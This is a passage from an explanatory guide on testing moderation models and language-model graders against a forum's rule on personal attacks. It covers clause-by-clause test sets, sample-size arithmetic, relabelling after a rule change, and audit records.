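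Near-duplicate criteria weaken the protection, much as near-duplicate functions distort a label model. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tested a version that removes similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further. For the forum, random removal would sometimes drop the criterion against attacking a person and let an insult go unpunished. The moderators could always keep that criterion and randomly remove only the others.

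Developers can also test directly for undeserved credit. *MetaRubric* (2026) deleted the passage that supported a criterion and found that the grader could still mark the criterion as met. The forum could run this check by deleting "Late winter is usually better" from a draft and asking again whether the draft says when to prune. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to find and repair faulty criteria before training.

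Checks with stronger judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the chatbot write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as training goes well. When they stopped converging, the outside judges' scores had usually stopped improving too, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. With the weak grader, the training grader's score kept rising until almost the end, so it gave no such warning.

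## Testing the model against the norm and revising the rules

A final model can match its training labels and still fail to follow the forum's rule. When functions D and E outvoted A by reacting to swearing, the combined labels were wrong on 37.5% of comments. A model that reproduced those labels perfectly would agree with the panel on only 62.5% of comments, but a test against the labels would rank it above a model that followed the rule perfectly.

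Hand-labelled data can have the same problem. *DefVerify* (2024) compared the written definitions behind six widely used hate speech datasets with what models trained on the data could recognise. For most of the datasets, the models missed things that the definition mentioned.

The moderators therefore need to compare the model with human verdicts, in four ways:

- They use fresh random comments to estimate how the model does in ordinary use. Once they have read its errors on a test set and revised the functions, that set no longer gives an unbiased score.
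- They write test cases for each clause of the rule, including its exceptions.
- They score the comments on which every function abstains separately. An overall agreement of 90% could combine 98% on the 60% of comments that the functions cover with 78% on the rest.
- They compare results by group, as they did for the functions.

### Clause-by-clause tests

An ordinary sample may leave much of a policy untested. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, the model Gemma 4 judged posts already moderated by Bluesky and cited the rules it relied on. It never cited half of the 177 rules in its prompt.

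Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *HateModerate*, built a test that covers every clause of a real policy, the 41 hate speech guidelines that Facebook published in November 2022. Twenty-eight graduate students did the work in six steps:

1. Annotators searched existing datasets for hateful examples that matched each guideline.
2. Where they found too few, they wrote more or generated them with GPT-3. For the guideline against offering to change people's sexual orientation, they had found only three.
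3. Sixteen other annotators checked the matches. One rejection was enough to remove an example.
4. For each guideline, the researchers retrieved the 100 harmless posts most similar to the hateful ones.
5. They added harmless examples where these were scarce, again by writing or generating them.
6. Four more annotators removed harmless examples that had nothing to do with the guideline.

The finished set has 4,796 hateful and 2,908 harmless examples. Removing every disputed match makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes borderline cases that moderators have to decide.

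The researchers tested four detectors. Facebook sorts its guidelines into tiers by severity. Tier 1 includes dehumanising and violent speech, and tier 3 includes calls to deny people jobs.

| Detector | Hateful missed, tier 1 | Hateful missed, tier 3 | Harmless flagged, tier 1 | Harmless flagged, tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 22% | 50% | 31% | 27% |
| Perspective API, cut-off 0.5 | 35% | 66% | 65% | 54% |
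| Perspective API, cut-off 0.7 | 62% | 90% | 43% | 35% |
| Cardiff NLP's RoBERTa | 38% | 57% | 39% | 33% |
| Facebook's RoBERTa | 40% | 63% | 52% | 39% |

All the detectors missed more of the milder hate and flagged more of the harmless posts that resembled severe hate, as one would expect from detectors that react to harsh words. Most of them missed "MAKE WOMEN PROPERTY AGAIN!!!!", which contains no slur. Among harmless posts, they did worst on attacks against unprotected groups and on posts that quote or oppose hate. The forum's exception for reporting abuse covers the latter.

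Zheng and colleagues then trained RoBERTa on nine public datasets, with and without half of HateModerate. The extra data cut the failure rate on the other half from 42.3% to 27.5%. On HateCheck, another set of test cases, the rate fell from 36.5% to 19.9%. However, HateModerate includes 457 examples from HateCheck, so that test may not be fully independent.

The gains had side effects. On tweets about political opponents, the share of hateful posts the model missed rose from 52.6% to 66.1%. Balancing the hateful and harmless examples in the added data prevented this. The model also wrongly flagged more posts in which women reclaim slurs (67%, up from 47%), though judging by the percentages, the set probably had only about 15 posts. Across all of HateCheck's harmless posts, the share wrongly flagged rose from 20.5% to 22.9%. The paper gives two conflicting test results for this comparison,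 one statistically significant (p = 0.012) and one not (p = 0.80). The researchers treat the second as evidence that the data added no bias, but a non-significant result can't establish that.

A further comparison shows why each clause needs its own examples. After DynaHate, a large general dataset, was added to the training data, the model still missed 73.5% of offers to change people's sexual orientation. Adding HateModerate's other examples as well reduced this to 24.5%. The researchers probably generated many of the training and test examples for this clause in the same way, so the model may do less well on real posts.

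The forum can write its own cases in pairs that differ by a few words and should receive opposite verdicts.

| Clause | Breaks the rule | Keeps the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Members may attack an argument | "That is a stupid idea, even for you." | "That is a stupid idea, even for July." |
| They may not attack a person | "You prune like an idiot." | "I prune like an idiot." |
| They may quote an attack to report it | "He called you a 'clueless troll', and he was right." | "He called me a 'clueless troll'. Please remove it." |

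Moderators can also test a language-model grader by changing the rule and keeping the comment fixed. If the grader still flags a comment after the rule it broke is deleted, the grader is using some other standard. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) deleted only the rule that each unsafe example broke, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specially trained to apply supplied policies, changed its verdict in only 36%.

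### How many verdicts the gold set needs

If the model agrees with the panel on 90% of 200 random comments, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. The 95% interval is about two standard errors either way, from roughly 86% to 94%. Halving its width would take 800 verdicts. The estimate is much less certain for small sets of clause cases: with 18 correct out of 20, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

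Testing is even harder when violations are rare. If 2% of comments break the rule, 200 random comments contain about four violations, and a model that never flags anything agrees with the panel 98% of the time. A model that catches three of the four could have a true detection rate between 30% and 95%. Finding 100 violations by random sampling would take about 5,000 comments, or 250 hours of work if three panellists each spend a minute on every comment.

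The moderators therefore have to look for violations deliberately, but a test set with many violations makes the model's flags look more reliable than they are. Suppose the model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments. If half of the test comments are violations, 95% of its flags are correct, but if only 2% are violations, that falls to 27%. In the Bluesky study, four models' flags were correct 87% or 88% of the time on posts that Bluesky had moderated, but only 31% to 55% on random posts, of which 2.7% broke the rules.

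One solution is to sample flagged and unflagged comments separately and then scale each result up to the archive.

| Model's verdict | Comments in the archive | Panel checks | Violations found | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,500 | 200 | 100 | 750 |
| Not flagged | 48,500 | 200 | 1 | about 240 |

The model appears to catch 750 of about 990 violations, or 76%. But finding one violation among 200 unflagged comments is consistent with about 40 to 1,350 missed violations in the archive, so the true share caught could be anywhere from 36% to 95%. The moderators should put most of any extra effort into checking unflagged comments, especially those that members have reported.

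### Forbidding jokes about names

Suppose members complain about jokes on their names, and the forum revises its rule:

> Members may attack an argument but not a person. Mocking a member's name counts as attacking them. Members may quote an attack to report it.

*Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) distinguishes clarifications from changes that contradict existing labels. It recommends that everyone with a stake in the project approve contradictory changes, because such changes force annotators to review or discard earlier work. The forum's change contradicts some old "no attack" verdicts but leaves every "attack" verdict valid.

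The moderators write function N. It votes "attack" when a member's first name precedes a dictionary word that is one letter away from their surname, as when someone calls Heather Moss "Heather Mess". If the phrase is in quotation marks, N votes "no attack". It abstains on everything else, including typing errors such as "Heather Mos".

The old functions can cancel the effect of the new clause. "Ask Heather Mess, she knows everything" contains no rude words, so C votes "no attack" while N votes "attack". If N is right 90% of the time, C is right 70% of the time and one comment in ten is an attack, the soft label is only 0.30. If C abstained, it would still be only 0.50. If the panel instead checks 50 of N's "attack" votes and confirms 45, the soft label for such comments should be about 0.9, whatever the share of attacks in the whole archive, and the moderators can set it directly.

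A computer can then relabel the archive without further human work. Before retraining, the moderators must also add the names of the members in the thread to the model's input, because the comment alone doesn't show that "Heather Mess" is a joke about Heather Moss.

The retest includes 50 comments that mock names, 50 harmless ones that resemble them, all the older clause cases and a new random sample. Half of the mocking comments should use forms that N cannot detect, such as "Heather Moss-tly wrong". If the model catches 24 of the 25 one-letter jokes but only 11 of the other 25, it has mostly learned N's pattern, and the moderators need another function or some hand-labelled jokes. The older cases show whether the new training data has made the model worse at applying another clause, such as the exception for reports.

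The rules save less work than they seem to, because the gold set also needs new verdicts. This comparison assumes 300 "no attack" verdicts in the gold set and 1,800 in a hand-labelled training set.

| Task | Labelling functions | Hand-labelled training set |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on wording and examples | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Write N and check 50 of its votes | 5.5 hours | – |
| Recheck "no attack" verdicts in the gold set | 15 hours | 15 hours |
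| Label 100 new clause cases | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Recheck "no attack" labels in the training set | – | 90 hours |
| Total | 27.5 hours | 112 hours |

Hand labellers could close most of the gap by searching for altered names and rechecking only the results. Rechecking 200 results would take 10 hours, bringing the total to 32 hours, but any jokes the search missed would keep the wrong label.

Larger projects show the same trade-off. Ratner and colleagues listed changing specifications among the problems they designed data programming to solve. Bach and colleagues report that when Google widened its product category, a classifier trained on labels from eight new functions matched one trained on 12,000 hand labels but scored 5.1 F1 points below one trained on 50,000. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a project to relabel ImageNet, a large image collection, by hand. The team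 kept finding cases that forced it to revise class definitions, and annotators then had to revisit images they had already labelled.

Recording the reason for each label can limit the repetition. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that annotators record which guidelines apply to each example. If the forum later repealed its ban on name jokes, it could find every verdict based on that clause. The record helps less when a clause is new, because annotators could not have recorded it for older verdicts.

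Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, store past decisions and label each new post by a vote among the most similar stored cases. They collected 50,000 posts from the social network Xiaohongshu, kept 5,000 for testing, and compared results before and after a policy change that altered 20% of the labels. Moderators had to supply new labels for the stored cases, and with these, average precision fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. A fine-tuned model's average precision fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers retrained it after the change. The system's developers work for Xiaohongshu.

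### Changing the norm by prompt alone

A forum that uses a language-model grader could put the revised rule in the prompt instead of writing new functions. Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, tested how well this works for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They first had each model decide, without a policy, whether to remove or allow 500 health claims and 500 social media posts. Then they supplied a more permissive or a stricter policy and counted how often the model reversed its earlier decisions.

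Llama reversed 10% to 69% of the decisions that the researchers counted as conflicting with the new policy, and Mistral reversed 58% to 80%. These figures make the models look more resistant to the policy change than they were, because the researchers counted every removal as a conflict with the permissive policy and every "allow" as a conflict with the stricter one. In the researchers' own table of correct labels, a true health claim should stay up under both policies, so a model that still allows it under the stricter policy is following instructions. The next table includes only content whose correct label differs from the model's first decision.

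| New policy | Content | Llama reversed | Mistral reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Offensive posts it had removed | 67.0% | 81.8% |
| Permissive | Partly true health claims it had removed | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Stricter | False health claims it had allowed | 17.2% | 82.9% |
| Stricter | Partly true health claims it had allowed | 16.1% | 63.6% |

Llama therefore often relaxed its standards when told to but seldom became stricter about health claims. The same distinction affects how to interpret the fine-tuning results. After fine-tuning on the stricter policy for posts, Llama's reversals fell from 48.0% to 21.3%, which Barreto and colleagues call paradoxical. The percentages imply that most of the fall came from 99 posts that were neither hateful nor offensive. The prompted model wrongly removed 37 of these posts and the fine-tuned model removed 5, so fine-tuning improved compliance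 on them.

Larger models also have trouble with changed policies. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed models the same image under policies that required opposite verdicts. On a 100-point score that rewards correct changes of verdict, Gemini 3 Flash got 50.6, GPT-5.4 got 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 18.8. The researchers also trained a small model on such pairs, and it got 72.1. They labelled the pairs by recording facts about each image once and running each policy as a program over those facts, much as labelling functions do. *SingGuard* (2026) likewise warns that putting a new policy in the prompt doesn't guarantee that a model's judgements will change, and trains on examples relabelled under edited rules.

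The forum can still begin with a prompt, since changing one takes minutes, but it must test the grader on comments whose verdict has changed. If 0.3% of comments mock a name, a grader that fails to apply the new clause will still match a correct one on 99.7% of the archive. If the moderators use that grader as a labelling function, its votes will carry the old norm into the retrained model.

### The record an outside auditor needs

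An auditor who wants to know why a comment received its label needs the exact rule and functions in force at the time. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* recommends putting the effective date in both the title and the file name of the guidelines. The forum should keep every old version too. An entry for the new clause might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Norm | Full text of version 3, in force from 1 October; who approved it; what changed from version 2 |
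| Function | N's code, author and date; the clause it implements; its known errors |
| Coverage | N votes on 0.2% of the archive |
| Weight | Soft label of 0.9, set by the moderators after the panel confirmed 45 of 50 votes |
| Disputed case | "Moss by name, Moss by nature": two panellists voted "no attack" and one "attack"; their reasons and the date |
| Tests | Results for each clause and group, with the number of comments and how the moderators chose them |

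With the archive and this record, the auditor can rerun the functions, reproduce any training label, and look for weights that conflict with the norm. The disputed cases show where the panel made a choice that the rule's wording did not settle, and whether it decided later cases the same way.

The forum should also say which changes it avoided. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a study of whether published papers report where their human labels came from, changed its coding scheme only when earlier labels would remain valid. It often did this by merging detailed categories into broader ones. Merging avoids relabelling but loses distinctions, and an auditor who sees only the final categories can't tell they existed.

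The auditor also needs access to the final model to check how it judges new comments. They can then test it on the forum's clause cases and on new cases they write themselves, which the moderators have not seen.
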